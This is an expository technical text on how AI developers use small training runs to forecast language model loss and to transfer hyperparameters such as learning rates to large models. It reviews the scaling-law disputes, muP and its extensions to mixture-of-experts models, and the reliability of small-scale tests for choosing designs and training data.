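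Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, also traced the disagreement mainly to how parameters were counted. A language model stores a list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary, and Kaplan's team left this table out of its parameter count. In a model with about 10 million other parameters, the table makes up half the total, but in a large model its share is very small. Pearce and Song simulated runs from Hoffmann's formula at Kaplan's model sizes, counted the parameters as Kaplan had, and got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They then trained five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 with Kaplan's count.

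In this episode, an error that is large only in small models became a rule for building large ones. Small runs could still give the right answer, since Porian and colleagues recovered Hoffmann's exponent from models of 5 to 901 million parameters, using at most about 1/23,000 of Chinchilla's compute for each measurement. But they knew which answer to expect. A team working in 2020 would have had no large run to show which parts of its method still needed fixing.

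### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI published the most striking success. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the developers explain that they could not afford to tune a run of that size, so they built training methods that behave predictably as models grow. They then trained smaller models by the same method with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4, and fitted the curve

*L* = *aC*^*b* + *c*

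Here *C* is training compute, *c* is the irreducible loss, and *b* is negative. This is the compute-only law derived above, which applies when model size and the amount of training text grow together in a fixed way. The curve predicted with high accuracy GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data.

The developers also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve the short Python programming problems in HumanEval, extrapolating from models that had used at most a thousandth of its compute. They left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were very accurate for the group they plotted and almost as good for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. Other abilities remained hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but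 GPT-4 reversed the trend.

If runs with a thousandth of the final run's compute are large enough, forecasting takes little compute. A hundred runs of that size use a tenth of the final run's compute, and if each smaller size uses a quarter as much compute per run, a hundred runs at every smaller size add only about 3% of the final run's compute. OpenAI didn't disclose how many small runs it used. It made the loss forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, so the forecast served as a check on the run and could not have been used to decide whether to start it. The forecast also covered a single recipe that OpenAI had already worked out. The result is good evidence that small runs can predict the loss of a settled recipe, but much weaker evidence that they can replace the experiments used to choose the recipe.

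### How small the models can be

A survey that Lourie and colleagues cite found that scaling laws derived from models of 100 million parameters or fewer were unreliable. Lourie and colleagues argue that the laws exist even at 4 million parameters and that researchers miss them because they don't tune enough.

They tested this by fitting the law again with less tuning. With 4 combinations of settings at each size, no law was visible. With 16, the badly tuned runs still added too much noise for a reliable fit. A clear law appeared with 64, but it extrapolated poorly. Only with 256 did the law fitted at 4 to 34 million parameters accurately predict the losses of the larger models. In the best version, using all the runs, the typical error at 268 million parameters was about 0.004 bits per character. (Bits per character are a measure of loss that does not depend on how a program splits text into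 tokens.)

Small models are much more sensitive to their settings than large ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. With four random tries, the chance that none comes that close is about 72% at the smaller size and 27% at the larger. A law fitted to four tries per size would therefore tend to overstate the loss of the smallest models most, which bends the curve. Porian and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they corrected warmup, batch size and learning rate, which lowered the loss a lot for small runs and only slightly for larger ones.

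Lourie and colleagues also estimated that the effective number of settings that matter falls from about two in the smaller models to one in the larger ones. By their calculation, a result that takes 100 random tries when two settings matter takes about 14 when only one does, and more than 850 when three do. Extensive tuning is therefore necessary mainly at sizes where a run uses very little compute. For the four sizes in the fit, 256 tries at each size use, in total, only about as much compute as five tries at 268 million parameters.

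These numbers depend on the range of settings the researchers searched, which included learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.1. An experienced team would start from a much narrower range and find good settings sooner. Lourie and colleagues point out that rules for carrying settings from one size to another might also change the numbers.

Other choices mattered less than tuning did. Six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws. Choosing the best settings separately for each length of training halved the squared error on the test size, and lowering the learning rate at the end of each run cut it by 98%. This seems to conflict with Porian and colleagues, who found that the counting method mattered a lot and the learning-rate schedule very little. But Porian's team estimated how to split compute between model size and training data, while Lourie's team tried to predict the loss. Since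 the loss barely changes near the best split, a law can predict it well and still recommend the wrong model size.

### How far a fitted law reaches

Lourie and colleagues' test covered a factor of 8 in model size, or 64 in compute. To examine larger extrapolations, they fitted the law several times, each time to a separate sample of 128 runs at each of the four small sizes. The fitted laws gave similar predictions near the data but diverged at larger sizes. The estimate of the irreducible loss varied most between samples, because the reducible loss is large at small sizes and makes the irreducible part hard to estimate. At very large sizes, the irreducible loss is most of the total, so a comparison between two designs can depend on which one got the lower estimate of it. This happened in part when they compared two ways of building a network.

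The two published fits to Hoffmann's data predict the same loss for a small model but different losses for a large one. The original fit estimates the irreducible loss at 1.69, and the refit estimates it at 1.82. Both predict a loss of 2.53 for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, the original predicts 1.92 and the refit predicts 1.97. If the refit is right, reaching 1.92 would take about ten times Chinchilla's compute.

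Kaplan's law has no floor, so the whole loss falls as *c*^−0.05, or about 11% for every tenfold increase in compute. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, the same increase lowers the loss by 9.5% for a billion-parameter model but by only 2.7% for a model like Chinchilla. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the curve had to flatten eventually, but they saw no sign of this at the sizes they trained.

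An error in a single measurement also grows as the forecast extends further. If the irreducible loss is known, the law is a straight line on logarithmic scales, and Lourie and colleagues give a formula for how much each point affects the forecast. With four sizes, each double the last, a 1% error at the largest size shifts a forecast one doubling beyond it by 1%, and a forecast ten doublings beyond it (from 34 million parameters to 34 billion) by 3.7%. If both exponents are 0.3, a 3.7% shift corresponds to an error of more than a quarter in compute. In practice nobody knows the irreducible loss exactly, so the real uncertainty is larger.

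They conclude that a team should use most of its compute on the largest size it can include, though with fewer runs there than at the smaller sizes, because the largest size affects the forecast most. They derived this allocation mathematically and have not yet tested it.

The largest runs in their fit used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Even the low estimate for GPT-4o's final run is almost 50 million times larger, far beyond the range the test supports. OpenAI's forecast extrapolated across a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in compute. If that is roughly how far a careful team can extrapolate, a company cannot forecast a frontier model's loss from models that train on one GPU in an hour, and needs runs of around 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP. These runs still use far less compute than training near full size, but they must grow as frontier models do, which fits Josephson's suspicion that what counts as a small experiment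 keeps getting larger.

### From loss to ability

Companies want models that can write code or answer questions, which a low loss doesn't guarantee. Research on small models can use loss as a stand-in for ability if models with equal loss are equally able. Lourie and colleagues found that this tends to be true as long as the training data stays the same. They tested models on six multiple-choice exams covering subjects such as school science and reading comprehension. When exam scores were plotted against loss, models of different sizes, designs and lengths of training fell along one curve for each exam, although some curves were noisy and not all rose steadily.

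Loss is useful for comparing designs even when nobody can predict abilities. Suppose accuracy on some task stays at chance until the loss falls to 2.0 and then jumps. Small models with losses around 2.5 would show no sign of the jump. But if one design reaches every loss with less compute than another, it will also reach 2.0 with less compute, so researchers can choose it without knowing about the jump.

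Forecasting a model's performance on specific tasks is much harder than forecasting its loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had proposed a simple curve linking loss to accuracy. Accuracy improved smoothly enough to fit the curve on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, it got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, was too noisy, or showed no trend.

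The 39% figure partly reflects how people test models. On the CommonsenseQA task, the models in this study first improved and then got worse, whereas a second study with fewer irregularities in its results found a clean trend. The two studies used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences. On BoolQ, a reading task, the second study found no trend, but its models covered only a narrow range of losses. The first study covered a wider range and did find one. Some irregular tasks might therefore become predictable with better measurements, but a company couldn't assume this for a new task without checking.

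Models trained on different data can have the same loss but different abilities. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two large collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. The losses of two models on their own training text aren't comparable, so researchers have to measure both on the same text, and the choice of that text changed the result. On CoQA, a question-answering task, RedPajama looked like the better training text when they measured loss on C4, but C4 looked better when they measured it on computer code.

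A researcher choosing a mixture of training text therefore can't simply pick the one with the lowest loss at small scale. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend their method only for research that changes the model and leaves the data alone. But developers spend a lot of their compute on research that changes the data, as the Olmo 3 team did when choosing its data mixtures.

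## Carrying hyperparameters from small models to large ones

A scaling law predicts the loss of a well-tuned model, so a company that trusts its forecast still has to find good settings for the large run. Searching on a small model and copying the best settings to the large one often works badly. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) traced much of this problem to the way standard software sets a network's starting weights and learning rates, and proposed other rules that keep the best settings nearly the same as a model grows.

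### Why the best learning rate shifts with width

The width of a network is the number of units in each layer. In a language model, it is also the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the network. Yang and colleagues explain the effect of width with a very simple network, which turns one number *x* into another through a single layer of *n* units:

*f*(*x*) = (*V* · *U*)*x*

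*U* and *V* are lists of *n* weights each, and *V* · *U* is the sum of the *n* products of matching entries. Standard software initializes the weights randomly, with variance 1 for the entries of *U* and 1/*n* for those of *V*, so the sum starts at about the same size at every width.

A training step moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the output. Since every entry of *V* multiplies an entry of *U*, the step changes *V* in proportion to *U*, and *U* in proportion to *V*. With a learning rate of 1, the new weights are *V* + θ*U* and *U* + θ*V*, where θ depends on the input and the error but not on the width. The output becomes

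(*V* · *U* + θ *U* · *U* + θ *V* · *V* + θ² *U* · *V*)*x*

*U* · *U* adds up *n* squares that average 1, so it is about *n*. *V* · *V* adds up *n* squares that average 1/*n*, so it is about 1. The second term is therefore about 256θ at width 256 and about 4,096θ at width 4,096. As the network gets wider, a single step changes the output more, until training breaks down.

Dividing the learning rate by *n* would keep the output under control, but it would also shrink the third term, the effect of training *U*, to about θ/*n*. At width 4,096, the first layer would contribute only about 1/4,096 as much to the change in output as the second, so no single learning rate suits both layers. Yang and colleagues saw the same problem in transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, where a learning rate low enough to keep a wide model stable left its table of token representations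 almost untrained.

In *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer*, Lingle (2024) measured the shift in 24-layer transformers, each trained on 33 billion tokens with standard settings. The table shows the loss for each width and learning rate.

| Width | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.063 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3.84 | 3.76 | **3.71** | 3.88 | 4.03 |
| 512 | 3.01 | **2.97** | 2.99 | 3.38 | 7.40 |
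| 2,048 | **2.74** | 2.90 | 7.25 | 7.48 | 7.31 |

Each time the width grew fourfold, the best learning rate fell about fourfold. The true best rate at width 2,048 may be even lower than 0.001, the lowest that Lingle tried. Training the widest model at the narrowest model's best rate would have failed, with a loss of 7.25 instead of 2.74.

### The muP rules

Maximal update parametrization, or muP, gives each kind of weight its own starting variance and learning rate, which depend on width. In the simple network, the entries of *V* start with variance 1/*n*² instead of 1/*n*, the learning rate for *U* is *n* times higher, and the rate for *V* is *n* times lower. After one step the output is

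(*V* · *U* + (θ/*n*) *U* · *U* + θ*n* *V* · *V* + θ² *U* · *V*)*x*

The second term is now about θ, and so is the third, because *V* · *V* has shrunk to about 1/*n*. The other two terms become negligible as the width grows, so the output is about 2θ*x* at any large width, and both layers contribute equally.

These learning rates are for plain gradient descent. Most language model developers use Adam or a variant of it, which divides each weight's gradient (the direction and strength of the correction) by the gradient's typical size. Every weight then moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, whatever the size of its gradient. A unit in a wide layer sums contributions from *n* inputs, and training moves the weights in line with those inputs, so the *n* small changes accumulate instead of cancelling. The learning rate therefore has to fall as 1/*n*.

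| Weights | Starting variance, standard | Starting variance, muP | Adam learning rate, standard | Adam learning rate, muP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (token table) | Same at all widths | Same at all widths | Same at all widths | Same at all widths |
| Hidden | ∝ 1/*n* | ∝ 1/*n* | Same at all widths | ∝ 1/*n* |
| Output | ∝ 1/*n* | ∝ 1/*n*² | Same at all widths | ∝ 1/*n* |

For transformers, muP also changes attention, the part of the network that lets each token use information from others. Attention scores the relevance of one token to another by multiplying two lists of *d* numbers, a query and a key, entry by entry and adding up the products. At the start of training the two lists are unrelated, so the sum grows in proportion to √*d*, and standard transformers divide it by √*d*. Training makes queries and keys correlated, and the sum then grows in proportion to *d*, so muP divides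 by *d*.

Suppose a search at width 256 finds that the best learning rate is 0.0016, and the target model has width 4,096. The width is 16 times larger, so the hidden and output weights get a rate of 0.0001, while the token table keeps 0.0016. The starting variance falls 16-fold for hidden weights and 256-fold for output weights. If *d* also grows 16-fold, the divisor in attention grows 16-fold instead of fourfold. If the developer adds more attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation) and leaves *d* alone, the divisor stays the same.

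A team can choose constants that make muP identical to its existing recipe at one width, so that only the larger models change. Mistakes are easy to make because common software assumes the standard rules. Yang and colleagues recommend training models of several widths for a few steps and measuring the size of their activations. If the activations grow or shrink steadily with width, the team has made an error.

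The theory behind the method is incomplete. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2026) gave the first proof that the best learning rate under μP approaches a constant above zero as width grows, while under standard rules it falls towards zero. The proof covers only linear networks, which lack the nonlinear operations of real networks. After one training step, the gap between the best learning rate and that constant shrinks as 1/√*n*, where *n* is the width, so the gap would be about four times smaller for a proxy of width 4,096 than for one of width 256.

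It is also still unclear why the best hyperparameters stop changing at a much smaller width than the loss does, which Yang and colleagues called a puzzle in 2022. Transfer saves compute only because of this difference. If a narrow network behaved exactly like a wide one, the two would reach the same loss and nobody would need the wide one.

### The original tests

The cleanest test was on machine translation, where the models were small enough to tune directly. Yang and colleagues compared two searches that used the same compute. One tried 5 random combinations of settings on the target model, which had 40 million parameters. The other tried 64 on a proxy a quarter as wide, with 4 million parameters. Over 25 repetitions of each search, the median score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, was 35.33 for the proxy search and 35.00 for the direct search. The difference was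 larger for unlucky searches, with a 25th percentile of 35.27 compared with 33.62. For an equal number of tries, direct tuning was slightly better, though this advantage disappeared as the number grew. The proxy therefore helped mainly by allowing many more tries with the same compute. When settings were copied from the proxy without muP, training diverged: the loss rose sharply and the run failed.

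Yang and colleagues next tuned BERT-large, a model of 350 million parameters that learns by filling in missing words. They tried 256 combinations of six settings on a proxy with 13 million parameters, training each for a tenth of the steps that the full model needed. Each run used about 1/220 of the compute of a full BERT-large run, so the whole search used about as much as training BERT-large once. With the new settings, BERT-large reached a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a well-tuned published baseline. The same search also lowered the test loss of BERT-base, which has 110 million parameters, from 1.995 to 1.970.

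The largest test was on a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. Reducing the width to 256 gave a proxy of 40 million parameters. Yang and colleagues trained it with 467 random combinations of settings, 350 of them for 4 billion tokens and 117 for 16 billion. The target would train on 300 billion. About a fifth of the proxy runs diverged. The learning rate and the scale of the starting weights made the most difference to the rest, and most of the other settings had almost no effect. By the 6*pd* rule, the search used

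40 million × (350 × 4 billion + 117 × 16 billion) ÷ (6.7 billion × 300 billion) ≈ 0.065

of the compute of the final run, which they rounded to 7%. The resulting model had a validation loss of 1.98. A copy that they trained with GPT-3's original settings reached 2.03. On benchmarks, the new model was about as good as the published GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters, nearly twice its size.

Yang and colleagues disclose two flaws in this comparison. The copy used an older method of encoding each token's position in the text, which they discovered only after finishing the experiments. The new settings also made training diverge in the original's 16-bit number format, so they switched to a 32-bit format but lacked the resources to repeat the baseline in it. Some of the improvement may come from these differences. The BERT result is better evidence that the settings themselves help, and the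 translation result is better evidence about compute.

### What the saving is measured against

Running the same 467 combinations on the full-size GPT-3 model would have used about 11 times the compute of the final run, and 168 times the compute of the search on the proxy. But nobody would have run the full-size search. Yang and colleagues write that tuning at this scale is "not feasible at all" without their method.

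A developer who would otherwise have reused old settings spends 7% more compute with muP and gets a better model. If the whole improvement came from the settings, that 7% would have replaced the near doubling of compute needed to train the 13-billion-parameter model. A developer who would otherwise have tried five learning rates at full size, each for a tenth of the final run, would have used 50% of the final run's compute on those trials and would save 43 of those 50 percentage points with muP. The saving therefore depends on what the developer would have done without muP, which the experiment didn't measure.

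Transfer can also save compute by letting researchers debug failed large runs on small models. When a transformer of width 8,192 diverged halfway through training, Yang and colleagues carried its settings down to a model of width 256, reproduced the failure, and found that the attention scores were growing far too large. In another project, they reproduced the repeated failures of a 6-billion-parameter model on one with 100 million parameters.

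### What does not transfer

muP covers the settings that determine where the weights start and how fast they move. It does not cover regularisation, which stops a model from memorising its training data, because the right amount depends on how much data there is as well as on the size of the model. This matters little in pretraining on a huge body of text and much more in fine-tuning on a small one. For BERT, Yang and colleagues chose the fine-tuning settings by hand. They also warn that settings tuned on one dataset may not suit another, so a team that changes its mixture of training text may need a new search.

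Yang and colleagues found that transfer generally worked in language models when the small proxy had at least a width of about 256, 4 layers, batches of 32 text sequences of 128 tokens, and 5,000 training steps. Very small attention heads make search results noisy, so the researchers suggest keeping the head size *d* at 32 or more even when everything else shrinks.

Lingle, who works independently of the inventors, tested the learning rate in more than a dozen transformer variants at widths of 128, 512 and 2,048, and in a larger experiment with up to 10 billion parameters and 190 billion tokens. The best rate for the smallest model was usually also the best for the larger ones. Each learning rate in the variant tests was four times the previous one, so a shift of less than about twofold could easily go unnoticed.

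Transfer failed when Lingle added trainable multipliers to the normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers inside the network. It also failed with a common form of weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step, and with Lion, an alternative to Adam. In the last two cases, the results at widths 512 and 2,048 matched, and only the smallest model's differed. Averaging the smallest model's results over three random starts restored transfer for Lion. This suggests that the smallest model was too small and its results too noisy, which fits the minimum width of 256 that Yang and colleagues gave.

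### Depth, batch size, training length and separate modules

The original theory covers only width. Yang and colleagues found that many settings also carried over when depth, batch size or training length changed, but they had no derivation for this and found several exceptions. Later work supplied rules for such changes.

Each transformer block adds its output to a running total. Deeper models add more of these outputs, so developers multiply each one by a factor *r* that shrinks as the number of blocks *L* grows. Earlier rules set *r* to either 1/√*L* or 1/*L*. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling*, explain the difference by the number of weight matrices in a block. A block with two matrices, *W*₁ and *W*₂, adds *rW*₂*W*₁*h* to the running total *h*. If each matrix starts with size *a* and changes by *b* in one training step, the change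 in the block's contribution has two terms of size *rab*, in which one matrix has changed, and one of size *rb*², in which both have.

Training pushes all the blocks in a common direction, so these changes add up over *L* blocks, and each must be about 1/*L* to keep the total steady. If *rab* and *rb*² are both 1/*L*, then *a* and *b* are equal, and the starting contribution *ra*² must also be 1/*L*. With *a* = 1, *r* is 1/*L*. A block with a single matrix has no *b*² term, so its starting contribution can be as large as 1/√*L*, because random contributions partly cancel and their sum grows only as √*L*. Transformer blocks contain several matrices, so 1/*L* is the better choice in theory.

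In Zheng and colleagues' experiments on models similar to GPT-2, settings transferred reliably with 1/*L* but often failed to with the older 1/√*L* rule. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration*, obtained good transfer with both factors, and their largest model had a slightly lower loss with 1/√*L*. They also adjusted the learning rates to match each factor, and the lack of this adjustment may explain why the older rule failed in the earlier experiments. How to transfer settings across depth is still less settled than how to transfer them across width.

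Mlodozeniec and colleagues adjust the learning rate for batch size and training length by treating training as a path with random noise. The noise in the updates accumulates in proportion to the learning rate times the square root of the number of steps, so they keep that product constant. A run with four times as many steps should therefore use half the learning rate. Without this adjustment, the best learning rate shifted with both batch size and training length.

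The adjustments from these rules multiply. Suppose the target is 16 times as wide as the proxy, trains on 64 times as much text and uses batches four times as large. Training then takes 16 times as many steps, so every learning rate falls by a factor of four. The width rule lowers the rate for hidden weights by another factor of 16, for a total factor of 64.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also tuned settings separately for 13 types of component. This search has far too many dimensions to attempt on a large model, so they ran it on a model of 50 million parameters, with 1.6 billion tokens per run. Random search did badly because many combinations make training diverge, so they used a method that makes small changes to the best settings found so far. At this size, a model with one shared set of tuned settings needed 2.3 times as much training to match the result. When they copied the separate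 settings to a run with about 600 times the compute, the speed-up fell to 1.32. One likely reason is that larger models are less sensitive to their settings, as Lourie and colleagues found. This also means that errors in the transferred settings do less harm in a large model than they would in the small one.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Most leading language models now use a mixture-of-experts design. Parts of the network consist of many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. A model's total parameters include all the experts, but only its active parameters, the ones a single token uses, determine the compute.

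Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, compared muP transfer with a simpler method on models of this type. The simpler method keeps standard starting weights and one learning rate for the whole network, and predicts that rate from smaller runs. They trained models with 0.55, 1, 2 and 3 billion total parameters on about 120 billion tokens at six or seven learning rates each. For each model they fitted a parabola to the loss and took its lowest point as the best rate. A formula fitted to all these points gave

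best learning rate ∝ *N*^−0.22 × *D*^−0.35

where *N* is the total number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Doubling the model lowers the best rate by 14%, and doubling the text lowers it by 22%. For the muP side, they searched on proxies with 2 billion total parameters and about 200 billion tokens, then applied the width rules together with the additions for depth, weight decay and training length.

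They used each method to train models with 4 and 12 billion total parameters on 500 billion tokens. At both sizes, the model with the fitted learning rate scored higher on benchmarks throughout training. After a final phase on higher-quality text, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.5% on MMLU with the fitted rate and 42.2% with muP. On CMMLU, a Chinese counterpart, the scores were 42.8% and 40.6%.

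Zhou and colleagues attribute this to changes in network design since 2022. Many current models normalise queries and keys before comparing them, which keeps attention scores from growing with width. In their models, the values inside the network did not grow out of control under standard rules. When they calculated attention scores without the normalisation, the growth that Yang and colleagues had described returned. If newer designs have removed the problem that muP solves, its extra rules may bring little benefit.

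The result is a good reason not to assume that muP is best, but the test was narrow. The targets were only 1.5 and 2 times as wide as their proxies, so the width rule had little to correct, and any of the additional rules could have caused the gap. The fitted formula was also extrapolated only a short way. The 12-billion model used about 13 times as much compute as the largest single run behind the formula, whereas the GPT-3 target used over 12,000 times as much as one of its shorter proxy runs. Zhou and colleagues say that they did not test how far either method can extrapolate. By the 6*pd* rule with active parameters, the runs behind the formula used slightly more compute than training the 12-billion model on 500 billion tokens, although the formula can serve other models of the same family.

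The two methods also give different learning rates for long runs. For 100 times as much training text at the same batch size, the rule of Mlodozeniec and colleagues divides the learning rate by 10, and the formula of Zhou and colleagues divides it by 5.

Zhou and colleagues also found that separate learning rates for four groups of weights lowered the loss by no more than about 0.01 late in training, which they considered negligible. This could still be compatible with the 1.32-fold speed-up above. If the loss is about 2.1 and the irreducible part is near Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate of 1.82, lowering the loss by 0.01 is equivalent to using roughly a quarter more compute. This figure is rough because the two teams used different text. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also tuned more kinds of settings, in more groups.

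Vankadara, Haas and colleagues (2026), in *How to Scale Mixture-of-Experts*, found that muP transfers learning rates well when the number of experts stays fixed. When the number of experts grew with the width, the best learning rate often shifted and larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones. This happens because the network averages its experts' outputs. The parts that point in random directions partly cancel, shrinking as one over the square root of the number of experts, while the parts that point the same way survive. With 16 times as many experts, the random part is four times weaker relative to the rest, so a large model doesn't train like a scaled-up copy of the small one.

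Their fix depends on how the model grows. If the experts stay the same size, they multiply the starting variance of the experts' output weights by the number of experts. If the experts grow too, they start all of them from identical weights. Both changes restored hyperparameter transfer in small image classifiers and in language models with up to 2.5 billion parameters. The classifiers were tuned thoroughly, with at least 15,625 runs for each combination of rules and growth pattern, but each run lasted only 1,000 steps.

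*Let's Scale Step by Step* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used muP at much larger scale, to prepare a 155-billion-parameter model for Kakao, a South Korean technology company. Kim and colleagues first trained models with 0.6 to 30.7 billion total parameters at nine learning rates, increasing the width and the number of experts eightfold. The best rate stayed the same with muP and shifted without it. This is compatible with the result of Vankadara and colleagues because Kim and colleagues kept the number of experts that each token uses fixed, so the network never averaged over more of them. They also kept the depth fixed because they considered transfer across depth unstable.

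The researchers measured how the best learning rate changed with training length instead of relying on a theoretical rule. They trained a proxy model, a quarter as wide as the target and with 3.3 billion active parameters, on about 500 billion tokens and estimated the best learning rate every 10 billion tokens. A straight line on logarithmic scales fitted the estimates from 255 billion tokens onwards (*R*² = 0.95) and predicted a best rate of 0.000385 for the planned 10 trillion tokens. The fit is weaker evidence than its *R*² suggests, because the estimates come from successive stages of the same five runs and are not independent. The prediction also extrapolates to about 20 times the proxy's training length.

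The 155-billion-parameter model trained without any sudden jumps in loss and scored well for the compute it used. Stable training shows that the learning rate was not too high, but training would also have been stable if the rate had been too low. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the resources for the full-size runs needed to check whether the chosen rate was the best.

Their accounts give the most realistic measure of the saving. The five proxy runs used 6.5 × 10²² FLOP. Without muP, they would also have had to repeat the search on proxies 1.5 and 2 times as wide, adding 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Transfer across width therefore cut the search's compute by nearly 80%.

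Kim and colleagues report that the final run used about 98 times the compute of all the proxy runs together, but this doesn't match their model sizes. The target model had 17 billion active parameters and trained on 20 times as much text as the proxy, so its run should have used about 100 times the compute of one proxy run, or 20 times that of five. By that estimate, the search took about 5% of the compute of the final run, and the wider search that muP made unnecessary would have taken about 24%.

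The share is close to the 7% for GPT-3 in 2022, but the individual experiments were much larger relative to the final run. The GPT-3 search consisted of hundreds of runs, each with less than a thousandth of the final run's compute. Each of Kakao's five runs used about a hundredth, or 10²² FLOP, which is several days on a hundred H100s. Kim and colleagues needed runs that long because the best learning rate depends on training length, and they relied more on measurement than on theory to account for this. Proxy models can stay narrow as frontier models grow, but if they have to train for longer when the target does, the smallest useful experiment will also need more compute.

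## Choosing between ideas and stopping runs early

Many research decisions require only ranking two options correctly. This is easier than forecasting their exact losses, because an error that affects both forecasts equally doesn't change the order. Suppose two network designs have true losses of 2.00 and 1.98 at full size, and extrapolation from small runs gives 1.92 and 1.90. At that scale an error of 0.08 can correspond to more than a tenfold difference in compute, but the ranking is still correct. Often a team can skip extrapolation, train both designs at one small size and keep the better one. This works as long as the order stays the same at the target size.

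### What a wrong choice costs

A false positive is a change that beats the baseline at small scale but doesn't help the large model. It wastes the compute used for the larger test that exposes it or, if nobody runs that test, makes the final model worse. A false negative is a change that does worse than the baseline at small scale but would have helped the large model. It uses no extra compute, but the company misses the improvement and won't find out unless somebody retests the idea.

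Screening ideas with very small runs saves compute but can discard good ideas. Suppose a company has 100 ideas, of which 10 would help at full scale, and a test with 1% of the final run's compute identifies them reliably. Testing all 100 this way would use as much compute as the final run. The company could first screen them with runs that each use a hundredth as much compute as one of these tests. If the screen passes 8 of the 10 good ideas and 18 of the 90 others, the screen uses 1% of the final run's compute and the 26 larger tests use 26%. The company saves almost three quarters of the compute and loses two improvements. A more lenient screen that passes 9 good ideas and 45 others would save 45% of the compute and lose one improvement. The better choice depends on how much the lost improvements would have helped, including in later models, since an improvement to training can benefit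 those too.

Some of these errors come from chance. Each run starts from different random weights and reads the text in a different order, so the worse option sometimes wins. Repeating the small runs reduces this problem. Other errors occur because the ranking of the options changes with scale, and then repeating the small runs only makes the team more confident in the wrong answer.

### Where to put the normalisation layers

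Lourie and colleagues tried to use small runs to settle where to put the normalisation layers in a transformer, a question that had taken the field almost three years to answer. The original 2017 design normalised the running total after each addition (post-norm). A 2018 variant normalises only the input to each part of a block (pre-norm). A 2019 comparison favoured pre-norm in most settings but post-norm for machine translation with plenty of data. Researchers settled on pre-norm only in 2020, after a theoretical analysis.

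Lourie's team trained pre-norm and post-norm models at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. They tried 128 random combinations of settings at each size for pre-norm, and 511, 512 and 128 at the three sizes, respectively, for post-norm. They fitted a scaling law for each design to the two smaller sizes and checked it against the largest.

Before comparing the designs, they ran four diagnostics. First, they checked whether the losses followed the distribution expected after enough tuning. Pre-norm matched it readily, but post-norm did so only among its very best runs. Second, they checked whether tuning became easier as the models grew. Pre-norm's losses clustered more and more tightly near the best value, while post-norm's kept a second cluster at a worse one. Third, they confirmed that models with equal loss had similar exam scores whichever design they used. Finally, they compared the scaling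 laws with the results at 134 million parameters. The pre-norm law fitted very well, and the post-norm law reasonably well.

Pre-norm scaled better than post-norm over the sizes tested. Beyond those sizes, the predicted winner depended on an assumption about the irreducible loss. Post-norm eventually overtook pre-norm if each design had its own irreducible loss, but pre-norm stayed ahead if both shared one fitted value.

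Very small differences in this constant can reverse the result. Suppose two fitted laws give these losses, where *m* is compute as a multiple of the largest run tested:

pre-norm: 1.80 + 0.90 × *m*^−0.15

post-norm: 1.79 + 0.93 × *m*^−0.15

At *m* = 1, pre-norm has the lower loss, 2.70 against 2.72. Post-norm is better above about *m* = 1,500. Raising the post-norm constant by 0.01, from 1.79 to 1.80, would put pre-norm ahead at every size. For comparison, the two published fits to Hoffmann and colleagues' data differ by 0.13 in their estimates of the irreducible loss.

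The more natural assumption is that both designs have the same irreducible loss, because that loss should depend only on the text, and both train on the same text. The check at 134 million parameters didn't settle this, since both versions of the fit predicted the results about equally well. Lourie's team chose pre-norm because it was easier to tune at every step and did better in the range where the laws are most reliable. They also knew that the field had chosen pre-norm. A team comparing two new designs would have to make the same judgement without a known answer to confirm it, or do a much larger run.

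### Why training data is harder to test

Loss is a reliable guide to ability only while the training text stays the same, so a team choosing between training texts has to compare scores on benchmarks (standard tests of ability). These scores fluctuate more than loss does. Small models also fail many of the questions, and if they all score near zero on a benchmark, the team can't use it to tell a good data mixture from a bad one.

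In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured how often experiments with small models identify the better of two training datasets. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 collections of text that differed in their sources and in how strictly they were filtered. They used three random starts for each combination, for a total of 1,050 models. For every pair of collections, they checked whether the one that was better for a small model was also better for the billion-parameter model. They call the share of correct choices decision accuracy, and guessing would give 50%.

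Tests with 150-million-parameter models identified the better collection in about 80% of pairs, judged by the average score on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. By the 6*pd* rule, each such run uses about 2% of the compute of a billion-parameter run, so testing all 25 collections uses a little more than half the compute of one run at the target size. The tests were wrong on about 60 of the 300 pairs, but the two collections in many of those pairs probably perform similarly, so a wrong choice between them does little harm.

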